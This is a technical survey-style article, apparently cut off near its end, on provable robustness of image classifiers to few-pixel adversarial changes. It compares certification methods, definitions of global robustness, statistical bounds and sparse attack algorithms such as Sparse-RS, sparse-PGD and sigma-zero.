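# Provable robustness of neural network classifiers to changes in a few pixels, and how it compares with attacks

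## What a few-pixel attack is and what a guarantee against it says

A few-pixel attack changes a small number of pixels in an image to make a classifier give the image a different label. The attacker can choose which pixels to change and set each to any colour, but can change no more than a fixed number k, called the pixel budget. The altered images are a kind of adversarial example, which is an input deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model err. Researchers build attacks to show that changing a given number of pixels is enough to fool a classifier, and certificates to prove that it is not.

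Few-pixel attacks came before guarantees against them. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the saliency-map attack, which uses the network's derivatives to find the input values that push the output hardest towards a wrong class chosen by the attacker, and changes them two at a time. On MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, the attack succeeded in 97% of attempts. It changed 4.02% of the input on average, or about 32 of the 784 pixels.

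Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the budget to one pixel. Their method needs no derivatives. It keeps a population of 400 candidate changes, each a position and a colour, and generates new candidates from them for up to 100 rounds. Changing one pixel fooled the network on 23% to 35% of the images they tried from CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes), depending on the network. The higher figure in their abstract, 68%, comes from a version of CIFAR-10 that already contains rotated, blurred and otherwise damaged images.

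### Scores, margin and safe radius

An image classifier is a function from pixels to class scores. The input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour image, which makes 784 numbers for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The output is one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Write y for the label that the classifier gives to an original image x, and $f_j$ for the score of class j. The margin of an altered image x′ is then

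$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x').$$

While the margin is positive, the label stays y. Once it is negative, another class has overtaken y and the attack has succeeded. (A margin of exactly zero is a tie, and a careful verifier treats it as unproved.)

The L0 distance, also called the Hamming distance, is the number of positions in which two inputs differ, here counted in whole pixels. The L0 ball of radius k around x contains every image within that distance:

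$$B_k(x) = \{\, x' : x' \text{ differs from } x \text{ in at most } k \text{ pixels} \,\}.$$

A certificate for x at budget k is a proof that no image in this ball has a different label, or equivalently that the smallest margin in the ball is above zero. Each ball contains the balls for smaller k, so each image has a largest k at which its label cannot change, called the safe radius. If the safe radius is 3, no change to three or fewer pixels alters the label, but some change to four pixels does.

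Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, call this quantity the maximum safe radius. Their formal definition uses balls with a strict inequality. Taken literally, this makes the radius larger by one, although their algorithm returns the smaller value. The difference matters when comparing radii across papers. The safe radius is defined for a single image. Ruan and colleagues average it over a test set and call the result "global" robustness, a word that other authors use for quite different properties.

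### Pixels and colour values

For colour images, "L0 distance" in the literature may count either changed pixels or changed colour values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 colour values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, do the same and note that Papernot and colleagues count each colour value separately.

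A change to k colour values touches at most k pixels, so a certificate for k pixels also covers any k colour values. But repainting one pixel can change three colour values, so a certificate for k colour values covers only k/3 pixels, rounded down. This difference mattered when Levine and Feizi compared their certificates with those of a rival method by Lee and colleagues. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the rival method's median certificate was for one colour value. It covers a change to the red value of one pixel, for example, but not a change to all three of that pixel's colour values. Levine and Feizi's median was 16 whole pixels, so the difference between the methods was larger than it appears from comparing 16 with 1.

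Attack results need the same care. An attack that changes 30 colour values may have touched anything from 10 to 30 pixels.

### The shape of the ball

Most work on robustness instead measures changes by the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value, or the L2 distance, which is the ordinary Euclidean one. Both allow an attacker to alter every pixel as long as the alterations are small. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. A few-pixel attacker changes only a handful of pixels, but by as much as the range of valid pixel values allows.

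An image with three greyscale pixels shows the difference. Every such image is a point in a cube with sides of length 1. If the original is the uniform grey image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) at the centre, an L∞ ball around it is a smaller cube, and an L2 ball is a solid sphere. With k = 1, the L0 ball consists of three line segments that cross at the centre and extend to the faces of the cube, one for each pixel the attacker might change. With k = 2, it consists of three square sheets, one for each pair of pixels, which also cross at the centre and extend to the faces but have no volume.

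This ball is not convex, because a straight line between two of its points can leave it. The image (1, 1, 0.5) differs from the original in two pixels and (0.5, 0.5, 1) differs in one, so both lie in the ball for k = 2. Their midpoint, (0.75, 0.75, 0.75), differs in all three pixels, so it lies outside the ball.

Real images have the same structure on a larger scale. *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the ball as a union of flats, one for each set of k pixels. Each flat has as many dimensions as its k pixels have colour values. The number of flats grows very fast with k. An MNIST image has 784 flats at k = 1 and 306,936 at k = 2. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about 2.4 × 10¹² for k = 5.

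Verifiers suffer from this shape because those that scale usually replace the network with linear bounds, which capture convex regions. An L∞ or L2 ball is convex already. An L0 ball has to grow into something convex first, and the obvious candidate, the smallest box around it, is useless. In the three-pixel picture that box is the entire cube, and in general it is the entire space of images, where no classifier that ever uses two labels can be robust. (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen work out the smallest convex region that does contain the ball, which is much tighter.)

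Guarantees for the other distances do not help much either. Switching one greyscale pixel from black to white moves the image a distance of 1 in both L2 and L∞. Switching k pixels this way moves it √k in L2, so an L2 guarantee needs a radius of at least √k to cover k switches. Attackers face a similar difficulty, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and switching a pixel from black to white is a large one.

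### A failed attack and a proof

Robustness on a ball is a claim about every image in it, so a single counterexample refutes it, but failed attacks can't prove it, however many there are. An attack computes the margin at the images it visits, so the lowest value it finds is at or above the true minimum over the ball. A verifier computes a provable lower bound on that minimum. If the attack finds a negative margin, the classifier is not robust on the ball, and if the verifier's bound is positive, it is. If neither happens, robustness remains undecided.

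Carlini and Wagner showed that a failed attack can make a network look far more robust than it is. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, had cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Their three new attacks, one of them for L0, succeeded on every image. Few-pixel attacks still differ widely in strength. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports results at k = 20 for a CIFAR-10 network trained against few-pixel attacks. One strong gradient-based attack left 75% of 2,000 test images correctly classified, while a random search left 35%. Running only the first attack would have overstated the network's robustness by at least 40 percentage points.

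A failed proof is also inconclusive. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), either the image is vulnerable or the bound is too loose. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's largest network classified 97 of 100 MNIST images correctly, and an exact verifier showed that 94 of these withstood every one-pixel change. A single pass of linear bounds over the whole ball, with no subdivision, was too loose to prove any of the 94 robust.

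A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe ball as safe, and complete if it can decide every case given enough time. A deterministic guarantee always holds, while a probabilistic one may fail with a small probability that the user sets beforehand, which was 5% in most of Levine and Feizi's experiments.

A certificate must be sound, but it can be incomplete. Completeness can take a great deal of computation. Ruan and colleagues prove that computing robustness exactly in the L0 distance is NP-hard, so every known algorithm for it can take impractically long in the worst case. The survey *SoK* (2020) found no method that was both complete and probabilistic. Deng and colleagues prove that their verifier is sound and complete, assuming that the optimisation solver it falls back on is too.

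*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) distinguishes verifiers from certification methods. A verifier takes a budget and tries to determine whether the label is secure within it, whereas a certification method returns a radius at which the label is secure. A complete verifier can also find such a radius by binary search.

### Three accuracies in a fixed order

Over a test set these per-image facts become percentages. Certified accuracy at k is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that carry a certificate for k pixels. Accuracy under attack at k is the share that the model classifies correctly and that a given attack with budget k fails to break. Between them lies the number everyone would like to know, true robust accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly and whose safe radius is at least k. For one model, one test set and one budget,

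**certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.**

The first inequality follows from soundness, since an image with a valid certificate for k pixels has a safe radius of at least k. The second holds because no attack can change an image's label within its safe radius. Misclassified images count as failures in all three numbers, because a certificate guarantees only that the label will not change, which can be true of a wrong label.

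Five invented images show the ordering at work. Suppose that their safe radii are known, which in practice they rarely are.

| Image | Safe radius | Largest k with a certificate | Fewest pixels in any attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | misclassified | – | – |

At k = 2, only A has a certificate, so certified accuracy is 20%. A and B are actually robust, so true robust accuracy is 40%. The attack breaks D but misses the two-pixel change that would break C, so accuracy under attack is 60%. A tester who sees only certified accuracy and accuracy under attack knows that the true value is anywhere from 20% to 60%, but not whether a better verifier or a better attack would close the gap. Closing it here would take both, because the verifier fails to certify B and the attack fails to break C. At k = 1, certified accuracy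 and accuracy under attack are both 60%, so the tester knows that the true value is also 60% without computing any safe radius.

If certified accuracy is higher than accuracy under attack, something has gone wrong. The verifier may be unsound, the certificate and the attack may count changes in different units, or the two accuracies may come from different models. If the certificates are probabilistic, some of them may also be among the few that fail.

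It is easy to overlook that a certificate must be no larger than an attack result only when both are for the same model. Levine and Feizi's classifier labels many copies of an image, each showing only a few randomly chosen pixels, and takes a majority vote. On MNIST its median certificate is 8 pixels. Their abstract describes this as comparable to the robustness of unprotected classifiers under attack, and a standard network did have a median of 9 pixels under the attack they used. But the 9 is for a different classifier, so it doesn't limit how robust the voting classifier can be. Against the voting classifier itself, the same attack needed a median of 31 pixels, so its typical safe radius may lie anywhere between about 8 and 31 pixels. Even the 8 and 31 are not perfectly comparable, because Levine and Feizi ran the attack on only 275 of the test images and counted it as a success whenever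 the classifier declined to answer.

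## Deciding what "global" robustness is to mean

Researchers use "global" robustness for at least three claims about a classifier. It may mean that the safe radius is large on average over a test set, or that a large share of the test set is certified against changes to k pixels. The strongest claim is that no k-pixel change alters the label of any possible input, including images that no camera would produce. A tester has to choose between these before running a verifier. The average can be high while most images are fragile, and the claim about every input is false for any classifier that assigns more than one label.

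### What an average radius hides

Ruan and colleagues average the safe radius over a test set, treating the test images as independent draws from the distribution of inputs that the network will face. In the 2019 version of their paper, they replaced the strict inequality in the definition of the ball, so their safe radius agrees with the one used here. Their optimisation problem still measures the mean distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label, which is one pixel larger than the mean safe radius. They also write that global robustness aims to capture the worst case among a set of inputs, but a mean cannot do that.

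Two invented models, each with 100 test images and no misclassifications, show the problem.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Safe radii | 4 on every image | 0 on 60 images, 10 on 40 images |
| Average safe radius | 4 | 4 |
| Share robust at k = 1 | 100% | 40% |
| Share robust at k = 5 | 0% | 40% |

An attacker who can change one pixel can make Q misclassify 60 of its images and P none. With five pixels, the attacker can make P misclassify all of its images, but Q still only 60. Which model is safer depends on how many pixels the attacker can change, which the average does not take into account.

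The two measures are related by a simple identity. If s(k) is the share of images whose safe radius is at least k, then

$$\text{average safe radius} = s(1) + s(2) + s(3) + \dots$$

For P the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, and for Q it is ten terms of 0.4, so both equal 4. Readers can therefore calculate the average from the share for each k, but they can't recover the shares from the average.

Ruan and colleagues' average also differs from certified accuracy in how it treats misclassified images. They compare the network's label after a change with its label before, ignoring the true label. A wrong label that is very hard to change therefore raises their average, but it counts as a failure in certified accuracy.

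### No classifier is robust at every input

Suppose a classifier gives label A to an image a and a different label to an image b. Number the pixels from 1 to d, and let $x_i$ be the image that has the first i pixels of b and the rest of a. Then $x_0$ is a, $x_d$ is b, and each image in the sequence differs from the one before it in at most one pixel. The sequence starts with label A and ends with another label, so there is a first image $x_i$ whose label is not A, and $x_{i-1}$ has label A. These two images differ only in pixel i, so changing that one pixel flips the label, and the safe radius of $x_{i-1}$ is zero.

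The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier works, so it covers decision trees and majority votes as well as neural networks. It also gives a quick way to find a fragile image. For two MNIST digits with different labels, a tester can check the image halfway along the sequence, keep the half in which the label stops being A, and repeat. Ten evaluations of the classifier are enough to find the step, among 784, where the label changes.

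For distances such as L2 and L∞, the usual argument is that some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a boundary between classes. This argument does not carry over directly to few-pixel changes, because two different images are always at least one pixel apart. The pixel-by-pixel path provides an argument for that case.

The label usually flips at a hybrid image, such as the top of a 3 joined to the bottom of an 8, where a change of label need not be a fault. Ideally the claim would exclude such images, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, point out that this would require a formal description of the meaningful images, which generally does not exist. Researchers have weakened the claim in other ways. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) lists definitions that cover only a finite set of points and others that let the classifier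 reject some inputs.

### Requiring robustness only above a confidence threshold

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen exclude inputs on which the classifier is unsure. Their measure of confidence in a class c, written $m_c(x)$ here, is the margin with c in place of the predicted class. A classifier is δ-globally robust for class c if, for every possible input x and every altered version x′ that the attacker may produce from it,

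$$m_c(x) \ge \delta \;\Rightarrow\; m_c(x') > 0.$$

The statement covers fewer inputs as δ rises, so the informative value is the smallest δ for which it holds. The verifier VHAGaR computes lower and upper bounds on this value by searching for the most confidently classified input that an allowed change can still push into another class.

VHAGaR encodes this search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1, here indicating whether each neuron is active. The program contains two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the altered input, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of 0/1 variables. To reduce the work, VHAGaR adds known relations between the two copies. For example, if the change blackens one pixel, every first-layer neuron not connected to that pixel has the same value in both copies. VHAGaR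 gets a good starting lower bound from an attack that searches over both inputs and changes. The user can stop the solver at any time and keep the bounds reached so far.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested VHAGaR on L∞ changes, brightness, contrast, blackened squares, patches, translation and rotation. The attacker cannot pick an arbitrary set of k pixels in any of these. The nearest case is the patch at full strength, where the attacker may set every pixel in a square at a given position to any value. The thresholds below are for squares near the centre of the image. They are percentages of the highest confidence the network can reach on any input, averaged over pairs of classes. A range means the solver's bounds had not met.

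| Network | Threshold, patch up to 3 × 3 | Threshold, patch up to 9 × 9 | Most confident image in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 550 neurons | 13% | 36% | 30% |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | 13% | 61% | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 550 neurons | 11% | 52–53% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons | 14–22% | 51–62% | 43% |

With the small patch, some real images have confidence well above the threshold, so the guarantee covers part of the dataset. With the large patch, the threshold is above the confidence of every image, so for a typical pair of classes the guarantee is true but covers no image in the dataset. A report of confidence-based robustness should therefore state what share of real images have confidence above the threshold.

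These figures also give a lower bound on the threshold when the attacker chooses the pixels freely. An attacker who may change any nine pixels of an MNIST image has about 3 × 10²⁰ sets to choose from, including the central 3 × 3 square, so the threshold for free nine-pixel changes is at least as high as the one for that square. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen did not measure how much higher it is. The threshold also depends heavily on the patch's position. On a 100-neuron MNIST network trained against attacks, the 9 × 9 patch needed a threshold of 93% near the centre and only 7–8% in a corner.

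Sampling makes the network look more robust than it is. For the 3 × 3 patch on the smaller MNIST network, the threshold estimated from 70,000 dataset images was 6%, less than half the true 13%. The estimate misses inputs outside the dataset, which a claim about every input has to include.

Other definitions measure confidence by the probability the classifier assigns to its chosen class. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) introduced a version in which no input above a confidence threshold may have a close neighbour with a different label. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found this too strict and proposed a symmetric version, which forbids a change of label only if both inputs are above the threshold. Suppose a small change to an image switches the classifier's label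 from "dog" with 95% confidence to "cat" with 60%. With a threshold of 80%, the original definition counts this as a violation and the symmetric one does not. The symmetric version suits a system that sends low-confidence cases to a person, but a system without such a check would accept the wrong label.

Their verifier, TwoSafe, handles networks with up to 500 neurons and 561 inputs, while the previous tool handled 15 neurons. The 561-input network recognises human activities from sensor readings scaled to lie between −1 and 1. With a threshold of 60%, TwoSafe proved both versions of the property for this network when each reading could change by up to 0.001, but found a real counterexample to the symmetric version when the limit was 0.01. A few-pixel attacker could change a value by as much as 2, which is 200 times the larger limit.

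*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a different property. There, a network is globally robust if a chosen output changes by at most δ between any two inputs within a small L∞ distance of each other. This definition suits a controller such as adaptive cruise control, whose output is a quantity. For a classifier, it does not establish whether the label changes, which was Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's objection to earlier definitions of this kind. Fukuda and colleagues tested their tool on 817 problems, including aircraft collision avoidance and traffic-sign recognition. Both 2026 tools consider only inputs that are close in L∞, so their proofs do not cover few-pixel changes.

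### Letting the classifier abstain

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, give the classifier an extra output that means "no answer". They call a classifier globally robust at distance ε if no two inputs within ε of each other receive different labels, unless at least one receives no answer. Such a classifier abstains in a buffer zone between the classes.

To build such a network for the L2 distance, they use a bound on its Lipschitz constant, the most by which a score can change per unit of change in the input. If $K_i$ bounds the score of class i and j is the predicted class, the abstain output gets the score

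$$f_{\bot}(x) = \max_{i \neq j}\,\bigl(f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)\,\varepsilon\bigr).$$

This is the value the strongest competing class would have if its score rose as fast as possible while the predicted class's score fell as fast as possible. If the predicted class still has the highest score, no change within ε can alter the label. Otherwise the network abstains. The check adds almost no computation to a normal prediction, and training can treat abstention as an answer that is never correct.

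If a classifier answers only when it has a certificate for k pixels, any two answered images with different labels differ in at least 2k + 1 pixels. Suppose two such images differed in 2k pixels or fewer. Changing half of the differing pixels in one image to match the other would give an image within k pixels of both. By the two certificates, that image would have both labels, which is impossible. Leino and colleagues prove the corresponding result for ordinary norms, where certifying at half the distance gives global robustness at the full distance.

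An attacker who starts from an answered image thus needs at least 2k + 1 changes to get a different answer, but may need only one to make the classifier abstain. A classifier that always abstains satisfies the definition, so the guarantee means little unless we also know what share of real images the classifier answers correctly. This share equals the certified accuracy at k. The classifier must also compute a certificate for every image it receives, whereas testing requires certificates only for the test set.

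Leino and colleagues' results are for L2, but one of them implies a guarantee for two-pixel changes. On MNIST, 63% of test images were correctly classified and certified at an L2 radius of 1.58. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing two pixels moves an image by at most √2 (about 1.41), so certified accuracy at k = 2 is at least 63%. The radius does not cover every three-pixel change, which can move an image by up to √3 (about 1.73).

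An implementation error can invalidate such a guarantee even when the theorem is correct. Leino and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz bound by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early can make the bound too small. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that earlier implementations are unsound in ways an attacker can exploit. They wrote a replacement and proved it correct with Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking.

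Work on Lipschitz bounds also uses "global" in another sense. *Lipschitz Thinking* calls a classifier "globally certifiable" if evaluating it once at any input gives a certified radius there. This is consistent with the impossibility proof because the radius is proportional to the margin and shrinks to zero at a class boundary.

### How close errors are when pixels are independent

The path proof shows that fragile inputs exist, but they might be rare. For one kind of distribution they are not. Suppose that every pixel of a greyscale image takes its value independently of the others, and let B be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Write dist(x, B) for the number of pixels that an attacker must change to turn x into a member of B. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, quote a theorem of the mathematician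 Michel Talagrand which, for an image of d pixels whose values all follow the same distribution, gives

$$\Pr[\operatorname{dist}(x, B) \ge t] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\Pr[B]}\; e^{-t^2/d}.$$

For images of MNIST size (d = 784) and a classifier that errs on 1% of inputs, the right-hand side falls to 1% when $e^{-t^2/784}$ equals 0.0001, which happens at t = √(784 × 9.21), or about 85. So at least 99% of inputs can be turned into a misclassified input by changing about 85 pixels or fewer, wherever the classifier's errors are.

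This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of a quantity that depends a little on each of many independent variables to stay close to its average. Changing one pixel changes the distance to B by at most 1. By McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that the distance is s or more below its average is therefore at most $e^{-2s^2/d}$, and the same bound holds for being s or more above it. The distance is zero for 1% of inputs, so its average is at most about 42.5 pixels. For all but 1% of inputs, the distance is less than 42.5 pixels above the average, so it is below about 85 pixels, the same figure as before.

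The distance grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. For a 224 × 224 greyscale image, the same calculation gives about 680 pixels, or 1.4% of the image, compared with 11% at MNIST size.

Real images need not behave this way, because their pixels are far from independent. Suppose that 99% of images are entirely black, 1% are entirely white, and the classifier errs only on the white image. The error rate is still 1%, but every black image is 784 pixels from an error. Natural images are less extreme, but neighbouring pixels usually have strongly related values. Pal and colleagues prove that a classifier robust to few-pixel changes can exist only if the images of at least one class are concentrated in a small part of the space of possible images. But a small volume is not enough to make such a classifier possible. If every pixel takes an independent value between 0 and 0.1, the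 images fill a tiny fraction of the space, and the bound above still applies in full.

### From a test set to the distribution behind it

A claim about the distribution of real inputs is weaker than one about every possible input and more useful than one about a particular test set. *Lipschitz Thinking* defines robust accuracy over this distribution, as the probability that the classifier labels a randomly drawn input correctly and is robust at that input. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates a lower bound on this probability, but the estimate can be too high by chance.

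Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple allowance for luck. If a share p̂ of n independently drawn test images is correctly classified and certified, then with confidence 1 − α the corresponding share p in the whole distribution satisfies

$$p \;\ge\; \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

If the verifier certifies 600 of 1,000 sampled images, the allowance for sampling error at 95% confidence is 3.9 percentage points, so at least about 56% of the distribution is certifiable at k. Robust accuracy is at least as high because the verifier is sound.

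If the certificates are probabilistic and each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, the tester should subtract another 5 points, which leaves about 51%. Reporting several budgets requires no extra allowance. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality applies to a whole distribution curve at once, so the same 3.9 points cover every k.

For small samples, an exact binomial calculation gives a better bound than Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose a verifier certifies 10 of 10 images. If the true share of images it can certify were p, this would happen with probability $p^{10}$, which falls to 5% at p = 0.74. A tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the share is at least about 74% (Hoeffding's inequality would give 61%). To claim 99% at the same confidence, the tester would need 299 certificates from 299 images. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's exact verifier proved 94 of 100 MNIST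 images robust to one-pixel changes, which gives a lower bound of about 88% if the 100 images are a random sample.

An average radius is harder to generalise, because a few very large values can dominate it. An MNIST radius could in principle be as large as several hundred pixels, and Hoeffding's allowance grows in proportion to that range. Ruan and colleagues used at most 5,300 images in their evaluations, according to Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen. With 5,300 images, the allowance at 95% confidence would be about 13 pixels, so an average radius of 4 would give a lower bound below zero. Counting every radius above 10 as 10 reduces the allowance to about 0.2 pixels and still gives a valid lower bound on the average.

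All these calculations assume that the test images are random draws from the distribution in question and that the tester fixed the model before seeing them. The first assumption fails if the distribution of inputs changes after deployment, and the second fails if the tester uses the same images to choose the best of several models.

Some recent methods generalise from samples in other ways. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes an algorithm that draws images from a generating program, alters each one at random many times, and estimates how often the label fails. This measures resistance to random changes, which will almost never hit the one pixel and colour an attacker would choose.

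*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses a set of calibration inputs to choose a setting of the system that guarantees an expected failure rate of at most a chosen α on the next input, even under worst-case changes. The next input must be exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that all orderings of these inputs are equally likely. The guarantee is an average over inputs, so with α = 5% the system could still fail on every image of a type that makes up 5% of the total.

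## Attacking the classifier to find how few pixels suffice

Every successful attack puts an upper bound on the safe radius, but a tester can't find the smallest successful change by trying every possibility. A CIFAR-10 image has about 5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 pixels, and each pixel in a set can take millions of colours. Attacks therefore start from some choice of k pixels and improve it step by step.

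*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats every few-pixel attack as a search of this kind. The search's state is a set of k pixels with a new colour for each. A proposal rule generates a candidate next state, for example by swapping one pixel for another, and an acceptance rule determines whether the search moves to it.

Many older attacks computed a change to the whole image and then cut it down. Carlini and Wagner pruned a small L2 change, and PGD₀ (2019) took a gradient step and then moved back to the L0 ball, which limits the number of changed pixels. Attacks that limit the L1 distance, the sum of all changes, are no substitute for attacks that limit this number. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) found that L1 attacks on standard networks kept a median of 97% of their success when the change to each colour value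 was capped at 32/255 or less, with the changes spread over more values.

A small calculation shows how much the acceptance rule matters. Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful to the attacker, that an attack with k = 20 succeeds once 10 of its pixels are helpful, and that the gradient contains no information about which pixels these are. If the attack moves to every candidate, each set it tries has at most this chance of success:

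$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx \frac{1}{70{,}000{,}000}.$$

Now suppose the attack swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps a swap only if the margin falls. With j helpful pixels already in the set, a swap improves the set if it replaces one of the 20 − j unhelpful pixels with one of the 50 − j missing helpful ones. This has probability (20 − j)(50 − j) / (20 × 1,004), which is about 1 in 20 at the start and 1 in 45 for the last pixel needed. The ten expected waiting times add up to only 300 steps.

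### Searching at random

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, built an attack on this principle. It starts with k random pixels and sets each of their colour values to 0 or 1 at random, so every changed pixel has one of eight extreme colours. At each step it replaces some of these pixels with random others, also given random extreme colours, and evaluates the classifier. It keeps the new set only if the margin falls. It replaces fewer pixels per step as the run goes on, so the search is broad at first and becomes finer.

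The attack is black-box, which means it requires the classifier's scores but not its weights or gradients. It still beat the gradient-based attacks of its time. With 50 changed pixels, about 0.1% of an ImageNet image, and 10,000 evaluations per image, it raised the error rates of two standard networks to 98.2% and 95.8%. The best gradient-based attack limited to the same number of pixels raised them to 87.0% and 81.2%.

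Sparse-RS also showed that two MNIST classifiers were less robust than they had seemed. These classifiers solve an optimisation problem for each prediction, so their gradients take too much computation to obtain. At k = 12, an earlier black-box attack with ten restarts had raised their error rates to 31% and 23% on 100 images. Sparse-RS, with five restarts of 10,000 evaluations each, raised them to 55% and 51%.

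### Following the gradient

Random search wastes evaluations when the gradient could indicate which pixels to change. But each pixel is either in the set of pixels to change or not, and gradient methods can't directly optimize a yes-or-no choice. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) replaces that choice with a continuous score for each pixel and uses the k pixels with the highest scores as the current set.

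Their attack, sparse-PGD, also stores a proposed colour change for every pixel. Write s for the scores, p for the colour changes, and $g_s$ and $g_p$ for the gradients of the classification loss with respect to each. The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. One step is

$$p \leftarrow \text{clip}\bigl(p + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_p)\bigr), \qquad s \leftarrow s + \beta\,\frac{g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert_2},$$

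where α and β are step sizes and clipping keeps the colours valid. The attack then selects the top k pixels again. This selection has no useful derivative, so the attack computes $g_s$ as if each pixel entered the set gradually as its score rose. If the set stays the same for three steps in a row, the attack draws new random scores.

The projected variant adjusts colours only in the k selected pixels. This is accurate for the current image, but pixels that enter the set later start with untuned colours. The unprojected variant adjusts the colours of all pixels. Both variants move to every new state, even if it is no closer to success.

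Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, solve a different problem. Instead of fixing a budget, their attack looks for the smallest number of changes that fools the classifier. A count jumps from 0 to 1 at the slightest change, so the attack uses a smooth substitute. If $\delta_i$ is the change to colour value i, the substitute is

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

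A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to this sum, a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, and an unchanged value contributes nothing. The attack mainly reduces the margin while the classifier is still right, and reduces only the smooth count once the classifier is wrong.

The smooth count alone leaves many tiny changes in place, so after each step σ-zero resets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the classifier is wrong and lowers it while the classifier is right. On one CIFAR-10 network, σ-zero changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 colour values with this thresholding and 3,070 without it.

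A single run of σ-zero gives a number of changes for each image, so it also gives the accuracy under attack at every budget. Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS need a separate run for each budget k. An earlier version of the paper, *σ-zero* (2024), explains that the two kinds of attack can be compared at a fixed budget by discarding every σ-zero result that exceeds it. In such comparisons, Cinà and colleagues found σ-zero stronger than sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 cases.

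Their budgets are measured in colour values, however, and the ranking reverses when the budget is measured in pixels. On nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist L∞ or L2 attacks, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that σ-zero left 19% to 37% of images correctly classified at k = 20, while Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS together left 5% to 14%. One likely reason is that σ-zero minimises the number of changed colour values, not pixels. It also tries to make changes smaller, although any success within the budget would be enough.

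### Proposing with the gradient and accepting by the margin

Zhong and Liu found that sparse-PGD was stronger than the random search Sparse-RS on networks trained against L1 and L2 attacks, but weaker on networks trained against L∞ or few-pixel attacks. They combined the two in an ensemble, sparse-AutoAttack, which runs unprojected sparse-PGD, projected sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in turn for 10,000 steps each, passing on only the images that survive. Each sparse-PGD step requires an evaluation of the network and a gradient, which takes about as much computation as two more evaluations, so an image that survives all three attacks takes the equivalent of 70,000 evaluations.

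For changes as large as a few-pixel attacker makes, a gradient can get even the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose that the margin depends on one greyscale pixel t as

$$m(t) = 1 - 0.8\,t + 1.2\,t^2,$$

and that the pixel is black (t = 0). The slope there is −0.8, so the gradient predicts that turning the pixel white (t = 1) will lower the margin from 1 to 0.2. In fact the margin rises to 1.4. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves that for a pixel with C colour values, such a prediction can be wrong by at most λC/2, where λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes as the pixel's colour changes. In the example λ is 2.4 and C is 1, so the bound is 1.2, exactly the error made. If the predicted fall is smaller than the bound, the gradient does not guarantee any fall at all.

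The paper's own attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), uses the gradient to propose candidates but accepts one only if running the classifier shows that the margin has fallen. To decide how to use the gradient, the researchers paused searches on 17 networks and compared the gradient's predictions with the true effects of single changes.

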